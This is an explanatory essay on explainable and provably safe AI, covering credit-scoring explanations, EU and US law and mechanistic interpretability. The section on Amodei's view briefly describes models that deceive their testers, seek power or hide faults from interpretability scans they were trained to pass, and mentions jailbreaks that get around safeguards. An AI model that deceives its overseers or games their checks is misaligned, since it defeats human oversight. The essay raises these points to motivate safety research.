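# Explainable AI and provably safe AI as targets for AI development and governance

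## What explainable AI and provably safe AI promise

Explainable AI is the effort to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose results people can understand. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, for example, both the applicant and the engineer who maintains the software should be able to learn why. Provably safe AI is the effort to build systems that act only when a checkable mathematical proof shows that they stay within stated limits. The most capable AI systems are neural networks, and nobody, including the people who train them, can explain in detail how such a network arrives at a given output. Explainable AI aims to reduce that ignorance, while provably safe AI aims to limit the harm it can cause, even if it is never reduced.

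Lists of desirable properties for AI often include both explainability and provable safety. In Stanford HAI's *Progress Toward Safe and Reliable AI* (2019), Steve Eglash treats them as separate requirements for uses such as aircraft collision avoidance. A verifiable system provably acts correctly over a range of inputs, while an explainable one makes clear which data, scenarios and assumptions led to a recommendation. Eglash is right to separate them, because a system can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

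### Why trained networks are black boxes

In ordinary software, a person wrote the rule behind each thing the program does. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay published in April 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food-delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a programmer added that option. A neural network gets its behavior from training instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a network as layers of simple processing units called neurons. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that represents the connection's strength. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the error in the outputs, and adjusts the weights to reduce it, repeating the process many times.

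Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of AI models, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Developers choose the layout of the network, the data and the training procedure, but not the weights.

Training produces a list of numbers, billions of them in a large model. The model's owner can see every number, but that would not do much to explain how the model works. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a network may spread one concept over many numbers, while a single number contributes to many concepts. No single number therefore has a meaning that a person could look up. Whole neurons are only slightly easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe neurons that respond strongly to several concepts with no connection that a person can see, and that influence the model's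 behaviour on each of them. By 2025 Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million "features", combinations of neurons that match a recognisable concept, in one medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion or more.

A *black box* is a model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose computation they cannot follow. People also call a model a black box when its owner keeps it secret, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) takes this distinction from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and gives the example of a tool that courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The tool is proprietary, but its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to follow, so people could understand it if its owner disclosed how it works.

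Disclosure would not make a large neural network understandable. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, observe that even designers with full access to the training process may not understand it. They argue that some of this opacity may be irreducible, partly because training is sensitive to its starting weights, so a small initial difference can grow into a large one. But this argument is mainly about how a network came to have its weights. Once training stops, researchers can examine the finished network's parts as often as they like. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to work out which internal parts of a network produce its behaviour, and how.

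### From a nice feature to a target

Hardly anyone objects to explanations or proofs that require no trade-offs, but making explainability or provable safety a target is stricter. Developers then design the system to have that property, even if this makes the system worse in other respects or means not building it at all. The American credit-scoring company FICO is a modest example. It trains its credit models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, and Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the company gives interpretability as a motive for that choice.

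Governments can make provable safety or explainability a condition of releasing an AI system. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) compare this to the approval of medicines. A drug company has to satisfy a regulator's experts before it may sell a drug, and the developer of a potentially harmful AI system would have to prove that the system meets safety standards before deploying it. In *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) point out that a safety-critical system may need explanation to obtain certification, and that nobody can put the system on the market without it.

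Someone can support interpretability as a development target without wanting the law to require it. Amodei set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but in the same essay he opposed a legal mandate at that stage because he thought it was unclear what a law should require companies to do.

Both targets have drawbacks. Beaudouin and colleagues list seven kinds for explanations, including lower accuracy and details that help people game the system. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) write in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* that developers may need to change the software before they can complete a proof, and then restrict how anyone deploys it so that the proof still applies.

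### Transparency, explanation and readability

People who ask for "explainable" AI may be asking for quite different things.

*Transparency* is the broadest of these terms. Beaudouin and colleagues use it to mean access to information about a system, whether or not anyone can understand that information. A company that publishes its network's weights makes the network more transparent but doesn't explain it, because explaining requires turning the raw information into a form people can understand.

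A *local explanation* accounts for one decision, which is usually what someone wants after being denied a loan. It can be as simple as telling her which factor, such as a late payment, lowered her credit score, an example Jessica Newman gives in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*. A *global explanation* covers how the whole model works, which an auditor who suspects bias across ten thousand loans needs to know. It might look like a user's manual, with the model's objective, training data and known weaknesses.

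*Readability* is a property of the model itself, and means that a person can follow its entire computation. Lipton's test is whether someone can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses much the same test. Readability depends more on a model's size than on its type. A points score with five factors passes the test and one with ten thousand fails, although the arithmetic is the same. Lipton adds that a compact neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

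If a model is not readable, a separate method has to explain its outputs. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of an output that such a method produces afterwards, often by using a second, simpler model that approximates the black box. The account can be clear and plausible but still wrong. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computed. Beaudouin and colleagues treat "local" and "post hoc" as synonyms, but it is better to keep them separate. A local explanation covers a single decision, and with a readable model one can give it by working through the model's own calculation, without a second method.

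### What a proof needs

A proof that a system is safe requires a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must do. A *safety specification* states which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system, as a formal model describes it, meets its specification in every case the model covers. Testing can reveal failures, but it cannot rule them out for untried inputs. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware), emphasise that verification can establish that bugs are absent.

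Proofs about software tend to be long and tedious, so people leave the checking to a *proof checker*, a small program that tests whether each step of a proof follows. Finding a proof may take years, but a computer can easily check it, regardless of its source. Tegmark and Omohundro base their case on this asymmetry, which would let people demand proofs from an AI system they neither understand nor trust and check the proofs themselves.

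However, the checker only verifies that each step of a proof is valid. *Did you prove it?*, from the community around the proof-checking program Lean, warns that a user can override Lean's standard definition of the natural numbers and then prove a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but isn't. Lean would accept every step, so a person still has to read the statement and confirm that it means what it should.

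Formal verification offers only guarantees *relative to assumptions*, meaning that the proven result follows if the assumptions hold. Murray and van Oorschot define a proof as an argument about a formal model of a system, never about the deployed system itself, so the guarantee applies to the real machine only as far as the model matches it. They liken the assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. *What the Proofs Assume* lists those for the seL4 kernel, whose proof assumes that the hardware works properly, that about 340 lines of low-level code (on one family of processors) are correct, and that some 1,200 lines of start-up code have worked correctly. The developers regard the list as an advantage because anyone who doubts the kernel can examine a few specific points instead of many thousands of lines of code. That seems fair, provided the list is complete.

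### One credit score, explained and proved

Suppose that a bank scores loan applicants with the formula

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + years employed

and approves anyone who scores 10 or more. Income runs from 0 to 10, debt from 0 to 5, and years employed from 0 to 3, in whatever units the bank likes.

An applicant has an income of 6, a debt of 2 and one year in her job. Her score is 12 − 6 + 1 = 7, which is 3 points short, so the bank refuses her. Because the model is readable, a few lines of arithmetic explain the decision. With a debt of 1, she would score 12 − 3 + 1 = 10, and the bank would approve the loan. An income of 7.5 would also bring her score to 10. Staying in her job would not be enough, because even three full years would bring her only to 9.

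She can act on that, but it gives no assurance about the next applicant, who has an income of 3, no debt and three years in his job. His score is 6 − 0 + 3 = 9, so the bank refuses him too. The advice to reduce debt doesn't help him because he has none.

Now take a claim about everybody: raising an applicant's income never turns an approval into a refusal. As a specification, it reads as follows. Take any debt *d*, any number of years *y*, and any two incomes *a* and *b*, with *b* higher than *a*. If the bank approves an applicant with (*a*, *d*, *y*), it must also approve one with (*b*, *d*, *y*). To prove it, subtract one score from the other:

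score(*b*, *d*, *y*) − score(*a*, *d*, *y*) = 2*b* − 2*a* = 2(*b* − *a*) > 0

Debt and years cancel out. If the score at income *a* is at least 10, the score at income *b* is higher, and the bank approves. The argument doesn't depend on any particular applicant's figures, so it covers all applicants, including future ones. It shows the woman with the score of 7 that a higher income would do no harm, but not why the bank refused her or what she could have changed.

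The proof also covers only what the specification states. A bank that refused every applicant would satisfy the specification, since it would have no approvals to reverse. To guarantee that loans are fair, or available at all, people have to add those requirements to the specification and prove that the system meets them.

Assumptions can fail even in a case this small. The bank could prove that nobody with an income below 3.5 gets a loan, assuming that years employed never exceed 3. The best such applicant has no debt and three years' employment, and so scores less than 7 + 3 = 10. But if a clerk enters eight years for an applicant with an income of 1 and no debt, the score is 2 + 8 = 10, and the loan goes through. The proof is still valid, but the entry violates its assumption about years employed.

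Both jobs become much harder when a neural network replaces the formula. The bank can no longer show the applicant the calculation, so it uses a post-hoc method, whose explanation may not be faithful to the network. The proof is harder because it has to account for the network's many interacting weights, and no terms cancel to simplify it. But a proof only has to pass a checker, while an explanation has to be understood by a person. This is why Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) can argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a system may have a quantitative safety guarantee even if it remains uninterpretable. Understanding a system doesn't provide a guarantee either. Barez and colleagues report that researchers can identify a mechanism inside a model, confirm that it helps cause some behaviour, and still be unable to control that behaviour reliably.

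### Four views, and what divides them

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what to require. Some hold that institutions owe people reasons for automated decisions, as American banks already must give when they refuse a loan. Amodei wants developers to understand a powerful model before they deploy it. Tegmark and Omohundro would let powerful AI act only with a proof of safety, and Guaranteed Safe AI, the programme of Dalrymple and colleagues, is a family of designs for meeting that requirement. Others would require neither explanation nor proof and would rely mainly on testing, independent audits and liability. Part of their case comes from Newman, who argues in a Brookings essay that explanation earns no trust without such measures.

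This is partly a dispute about values, about who owes what to whom, but much of it depends on questions that evidence can help settle. Are explanations of black-box models accurate, or should important decisions be left to models that people can read? Does a proof about a model of the world protect anyone in the real world? How large a system can anyone verify? Would an explanation or a proof still be useful if the system were more capable than the people examining it? If a government required either one, could it tell whether the requirement had been met?

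## The view that people are owed reasons for automated decisions

Supporters of a right to explanation think that institutions owe reasons to the people their decisions affect, such as the loan applicant who scored 7 when the bank wanted 10. She may need the reasons to correct a mistake, find out whether the bank discriminated against her, or plan what to change. She may also be entitled to them as a matter of respect, whatever she does with them.

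The easiest argument to defend is that reasons help people find mistakes. Suppose the applicant has paid off half her debt, but the bank's file still lists a debt of 2. With her actual debt of 1, her score is 10, and the bank should have approved her. She can't discover the error from a bare refusal, but she will spot it immediately if the bank tells her it counted a debt of 2. She is also better placed to spot it than anyone at the bank, because she knows her own finances.

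Discrimination is harder to see in a single refusal, because it usually shows up only when someone compares groups. But a person who learns that a lender used her sex or her address at least knows what to compare. People can also pool what they learn. Turki (2026) notes in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber drivers have used requests for their personal data to defend their rights at work. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that people cannot challenge an unfair, discriminatory or wrong decision about credit, insurance, jobs or housing if they get no insight into it.

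An applicant can use the reasons to plan even if the refusal was correct and lawful. In 1976, when the United States Congress required lenders to give reasons, the Senate committee wrote in its report that it expected the requirement to help rejected applicants learn where their credit fell short, as well as to discourage discrimination and expose errors.

Respect is the only one of the four grounds that still applies when the decision is right and nothing can change it. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on "informed self-advocacy". Because institutions have power over people's lives, people need to understand the rules those institutions apply in order to look after their own interests.

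One objection is that human officials are often no better at giving reasons. A loan officer may distrust an applicant without knowing why, and then invent a respectable reason. Supporters can reply that the applicant can question the officer, and a manager can overrule her. That is true, but it supports a right to human review at least as much as a right to an explanation. Human review also depends on explanation, because a reviewer who doesn't know how a score was produced has little basis for judging the decision.

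### Three ways to produce a reason

A bank that scores applicants with a neural network needs a post-hoc method to produce reasons for its decisions, and three such methods come up repeatedly in the legal debate.

**Local surrogate models.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). LIME builds a simple stand-in for the black box, called a surrogate, that only has to be right near a single case:

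1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's data, with a little more income here or a little less debt there.
2. Run every copy through the black box and record the score.
3. Weight each copy by how close it is to the real applicant.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few factors, to the recorded scores, so that errors on the closest copies count most.
5. Report the weights in the simple model as the explanation.

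LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *f* is the black box, π is the set of closeness weights, L measures how badly *g* matches *f* near the applicant, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

On the bank's formula, LIME would recover the weights 2, −3 and 1, because the formula works the same way everywhere. Suppose the bank switches to a network that counts income as before up to 7 and ignores anything above that. The applicant still scores 7. If the copies have incomes of 5, 6 and 7, the fitted weight for income is 2. If their incomes run from 2 to 10 and the copies count equally, it drops to about 1.3. The explanation therefore depends on the size of the neighbourhood, which someone has to choose. Either weight would also wrongly suggest that she could get the loan by earning more. However much she earns, her income can now raise her score only to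 14 − 6 + 1 = 9.

LIME can still expose a badly trained model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

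**Shapley values.** In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which treats the factors in a model as the team and the score as the winnings. SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and the average score among the factors.

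Let *v*(S) be the score that the model gives on average when the factors in the set S have the applicant's values and the rest have other applicants' values. With *n* factors, the contribution of factor *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out factor *i*, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S come before *i*. The second is the change in the score when *i* joins S. So the formula adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes.

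Suppose the bank's average applicant has an income of 7, a debt of 1 and one year in the job, which gives a score of 14 − 3 + 1 = 12. Replacing the average income with the refused applicant's income of 6 lowers the score to 10, so her income contributes −2. Replacing the average debt with her debt of 2 lowers it further to 7, so her debt contributes −3. Her one year in the job matches the average and contributes 0. Adding these contributions to the average score gives her score, 12 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 7. With this formula, the order of the replacements doesn't affect the contributions, because each factor adds its points independently of the others.

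When factors interact, the effect attributed to each depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose the model takes off another 2 points from anyone with both an income below 7 and a debt above 1, so that she scores 5, while a typical applicant with average figures scores 12. Replacing the typical applicant's income with hers first lowers the score by 2 points, and then replacing the debt lowers it by 5, because this triggers the penalty. If the debt is replaced first, the score falls by 3, and replacing the income then lowers it by 4. SHAP averages the two orders, giving −3 for income and −4 for debt.

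The contributions always add up to the gap, which is much of the method's appeal. But the number of sets to evaluate grows from eight with three factors to more than a billion with 30, so Lundberg and Lee's software estimates the values for most models.

**Counterfactual explanations.** A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the applicant's data that would have produced a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the method for data protection law in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). Starting from the applicant's data *x*, a program searches for altered data *x*′ that make the following quantity as small as possible:

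λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *y*′ is the score she needs and *d* measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to *y*′. It needs only the black box's outputs, so the bank can publish the result without publishing the model.

Either a debt of 1 or an income of 7.5 would get the applicant her loan, and which change is smaller depends on how one measures distance. In plain units, the debt change is smaller, at 1 against 1.5. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that factor typically varies. If applicants' incomes typically differ from the median by 2 and their debts by 0.5, the income change becomes 0.75 and the debt change becomes 2, so the program returns the income change. The program has no information about which change she would find easier, so Wachter and colleagues recommend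 giving people several counterfactuals.

The applicant learns from LIME that each unit of debt lowers her score by 3 points. She learns from SHAP that her debt lowered her score by 3 points compared with the average applicant, and a counterfactual shows that she would have got the loan with a debt of 1. The LIME and SHAP numbers match only because the formula is so simple. The counterfactual is clearly the most useful of the three for planning, but it may be the least useful for detecting discrimination, since it can leave out a factor that counted heavily against her.

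### The argument over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 bars organisations from making decisions about a person solely by automated means if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

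Neither article contains the word "explanation". The word appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, which states that people should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision reached. Recitals help judges interpret a law but do not bind anyone by themselves.

Scholars began arguing about this before the law took effect. Goodman and Flaxman wrote in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2017) that the GDPR would in effect create such a right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied the same year with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They pointed out that legislators had considered putting the right into the binding text but left it in the preamble. They also noted that Articles 13 and 14 use the same words about "logic" as Article 15, but apply them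 to information that organisations must give when they collect data, before there is any decision to explain. If the words mean the same thing in Article 15, a person is entitled to learn how the system works in general but not why it refused her.

In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles answered that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, above all to contest a decision. They also doubted the distinction between explaining a system and explaining its decisions, because anyone who knows how a fixed formula works and what its inputs were can work out why it gave a particular result. Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), thought both sides expected too much, and that a right to explanation was probably the wrong remedy for most of the harm algorithms do.

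Wachter and colleagues seem to have described more accurately how the GDPR's text on automated decisions came about, while Selbst and Powles seem to have better understood its purpose. In 2025, Europe's highest court gave more weight to that purpose than to the drafting history.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, identified in court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. When CK tried to enforce the court's decision, the City of Vienna told her that the company had already done enough, although it had given her nothing further. She sued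 again, and the Vienna administrative court asked the Court of Justice of the EU what the company had to disclose.

The information CK received was not much help. Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score indicated that her credit was very good, but the profile that led to the refusal classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), the opinion of the Court's Advocate General, or legal adviser, recounts that the Vienna judges saw a manifest contradiction between the two and doubted that the information was accurate.

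Their expert wanted CK to have far more information, including her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to have details of at least 25 comparable people whom the company had scored with the same rule at about the same time, so that she could check its account. This would have been a real test of the account's faithfulness, but it would also have exposed those people's finances to CK.

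In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the decision-making mechanism works and of its result. The court compared the law's wording across languages, some of which require the information to be useful and others relevant or important, and concluded that it has to be all of these. It relied most on the provision's purpose, reasoning that a person can't effectively use her Article 22 right to contest a decision if she doesn't understand the reasons for it.

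An adequate explanation describes the procedure and principles that the company *actually applied*, briefly and in plain language, so that the person can tell which of her data the company used and how. The company must give one even if its system is complex. The Court added that the Vienna judges could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not use the term. cdbf.ch's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, links the passage to the method of Wachter and colleagues, two of whom had earlier denied that the right to an explanation existed.

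In the Court's view, neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), goes further and rules out the mere communication of an algorithm. But the judgment refers to *complex* formulas, so a bank that used only three factors could probably still comply by disclosing its formula with a sentence or two of explanation. A company also does not have to publish its full algorithm. The Court therefore rejected the positions of both the company, which wanted to disclose almost nothing more, and the expert, who thought that CK could understand her profile only from the formula and the values that went into it.

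The judges also addressed the contradictory scores, saying that if Dun & Bradstreet used a different profile for the phone operator from the one it described to CK, it has to explain how it arrived at the profile it used.

Austrian law had a general rule that people had no right of access to information if disclosing it would reveal a trade secret. The Court found that rule incompatible with the GDPR. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person gets to see.

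This compromise is sensible, but it leaves a gap. CK has to rely on officials to compare the company's account with its formula, and under the judgment, they receive the protected information only when the company claims protection. A company that sends a clear, plausible but wrong explanation makes no such claim, so someone would have to suspect the explanation first. The Vienna judges did because CK's two scores pointed in opposite directions, but most people receive only one score.

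The ruling affects far more than a single phone contract because of an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. In December 2023 the Court decided that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender or seller "draws strongly" on it. A scoring company therefore can't avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to its customer. In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service firms about the judgment.

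### Article 86 and the Digital Omnibus

The GDPR leaves out decisions in which a person plays a real part. A bank employee who weighs a score alongside other factors is not deciding solely by automated means, and the score may not count heavily enough for the SCHUFA ruling to apply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. It lets a person ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that AI played and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

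Article 86 applies only to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III, other than those concerning critical infrastructure. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that the list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, infers that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR's right to explanation does not apply.

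It is less clear when Article 86 will start to have practical effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on AI has since become law, and was published on 24 July 2026 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It did not change the wording of Article 86, but it postponed many of the related provisions. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the amended dates. Most of the Act, including Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk, and set requirements for them, do not apply until 2 December 2027.

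Arguably, people have had the right since August, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. But a system may not legally count as high-risk until the classification rules apply. A consumer guide from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but it came out before the Omnibus changed the rest of the timetable. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a refused applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

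The Omnibus's changes to the GDPR are still only proposed. The Commission wants to rewrite Article 22, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, likewise objects that the rewrite would make it easier to automate decisions, and that other changes would let organisations tell people less about how they use their data. Article 15(1)(h) defines automated decisions by referring to Article 22, so rewriting Article 22 could change who gets an explanation even if Article 15 stays the same.

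That may never happen. Early in 2026 the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, produced a draft that appeared to drop the change (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks between the institutions must wait until the European Parliament has agreed a position too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). For now, Articles 15 and 22 are the same as when the Court decided CK's case.

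### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has no general counterpart to Article 15, but its requirement that lenders explain refusals of credit is decades older and much more specific. Since it was amended in 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled rejected applicants to a statement of reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must either include the reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

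The reasons must be specific, and they must be the main ones. A lender may not simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. It does not require the lender to describe how a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender can write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short.

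The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties for lenders that use a credit report or score from an outside agency. They must name the agency, disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute errors.

The commentary also suggests ways to choose the reasons, one of which is close to a Shapley calculation. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants and lists the factors on which she fell furthest behind. In the running example, these are debt, at −3, and income, at −2. But the lender may instead compare her with people who only just passed. If those people have an average income of 7, debt of 2 and two years in the job, their average score is 14 − 6 + 2 = 10, and she falls 2 points behind on income, 1 on years in the job and none on debt. Both notices are lawful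 and accurate, but the second leaves out debt, even though cutting it by one unit would have got her the loan.

Lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex models. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that a lender may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The circular was only guidance, but the duty is in the Act and the regulation, so it would remain if the Bureau withdrew the circular.

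### What these laws take for granted

All of these laws assume that a decision has reasons a person can grasp. A decision based on three factors obviously does, but when a network combines hundreds, there may be no short list that accounts for the result, and the lender still has to send one. A method such as SHAP will always supply numbers that add up. In the example with the extra penalty, it reported −3 for income and −4 for debt, but neither number shows that part of the problem was the combination of low income and debt. The European and American authorities both reject complexity as an excuse. Taken strictly, that means a lender should give up a model it can't explain, though in practice lenders may be more tempted to keep the model and simplify the explanation.

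The laws also rely on the explanation being correct. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", and the American commentary requires the actual reasons for a refusal. But LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches all work from a model's outputs, and researchers have deliberately built models for which some of these methods give misleading explanations. The Bureau's circular warned that lenders must be able to validate such approximations, and that this may not be possible with less interpretable models. The applicant can check whether the bank recorded her debt correctly, but she has no way to check whether it was the reason for the refusal.

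Finally, the recipient has to be able to act on the explanation. Someone can pay off a debt, but the expert in CK's case thought the company might also have used her date of birth and sex. An explanation based on those gives her grounds for a complaint but doesn't help her plan. Even good advice can go out of date, since these rules don't require a bank to keep the same model until the applicant has reduced her debt and applied again.

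Exercising the right can also take more persistence than most people have. CK won a final court decision in October 2019. More than five years later, the Court of Justice sent her case back to Vienna, where the judges still had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must tell her.

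## The view that developers must understand a powerful model before deploying it

The developer of a powerful AI model worries about what it might do in situations nobody has tried. The model could have acquired a goal its developers never intended, a tendency to deceive the people who test it, or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Explaining one past output, as CK wanted when a company refused her a phone contract, would not settle whether the model has any of these. People who share this worry therefore want developers to inspect the model itself before releasing it.

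The best-known statement of this view is an essay Amodei published in April 2025. He argues that a model's outputs are poor evidence of whether it is deceptive, because a deceptive model would use them to deceive. He compares questioning a model to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, since the answer might be informative but you wouldn't rely on it. Testing outputs is also a slow way to find jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safeguards, because testers have to find each one by trial and error. Amodei suggests that if developers could see how a model works internally, they might block jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge the model contains.

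Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan for models, with a high probability of finding faults such as tendencies to lie or seek power. He also wants developers to keep the scan separate from training. Machine-learning researchers hold back some data to test a model on examples it did not learn from, and Amodei thinks interpretability should provide a similar test of a model's values. If developers trained a model to produce good scans, it might produce them and still have the faults. Even adjusting the training after each bad scan makes the test slightly less independent, so he would have developers do this sparingly.

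Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable diagnostic tool within 5 to 10 years, but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive sooner, in 2026 or 2027. He called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Anthropic therefore aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. For the same reason, Amodei asked governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release, and to control chip exports to China. If the export controls gave democracies a lead of a year or two, those countries could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. That would require companies to slow down, and Amodei admitted in a footnote that he was sceptical they would, even within democracies.

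### From activations to a wiring diagram

A trained network's weights stay the same from one text to the next, but the outputs of its neurons, called *activations*, change with the text. A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 numbers for each *token* (a word or piece of a word), and these numbers define a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. The millions of features that Anthropic counted are directions in such a space.

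Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent three concepts. Texas could be the direction (1, 0), cooking (0, 1) and music (1, 1). A text about Texas might then give activations of (2, 0), for example, and one about music (2, 2). The first neuron is active for both, so anyone who studied it alone would see it respond to two unrelated concepts. Researchers call this *superposition*, and it lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons. It works as long as few concepts are active together, but a text about Texan cooking would give (2, 0) + (0, 2) = (2, 2), which is also the activation for music.

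To recover the features, researchers train a *sparse dictionary*. It learns a long list of directions *d*₁, *d*₂, … *d*ₘ and describes each activation *x* as a mixture of a few of them:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *a*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, and nearly all the strengths are zero. A common training method makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖*x* − (*a*₁*d*₁ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ)‖² + λ(|*a*₁| + … + |*a*ₘ|)

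The first term is the error in the description, and the second is a penalty for using many features. A dictionary with the three directions above can describe (2, 2) perfectly either as music at strength 2, with a penalty of 2λ, or as Texas and cooking at strength 2 each, with a total penalty of 4λ. It reports music because that penalty is lower. This is a good guess if texts about Texan cooking are rare, but it is wrong for all of those texts.

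The directions in a dictionary come without labels. To label a feature, someone has to look at the texts that activate it most strongly and decide what they have in common. Researchers now largely give this job to another AI model.

A list of concepts doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next. To trace those steps, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues build a *replacement model* in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a kind of dictionary to reproduce what the model's neurons compute, then run it in the neurons' place. The copy is never exact, so for each prompt they add "error nodes", which make up the difference but can't be interpreted. They don't replace the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and instead reuse the attention pattern from the original run.

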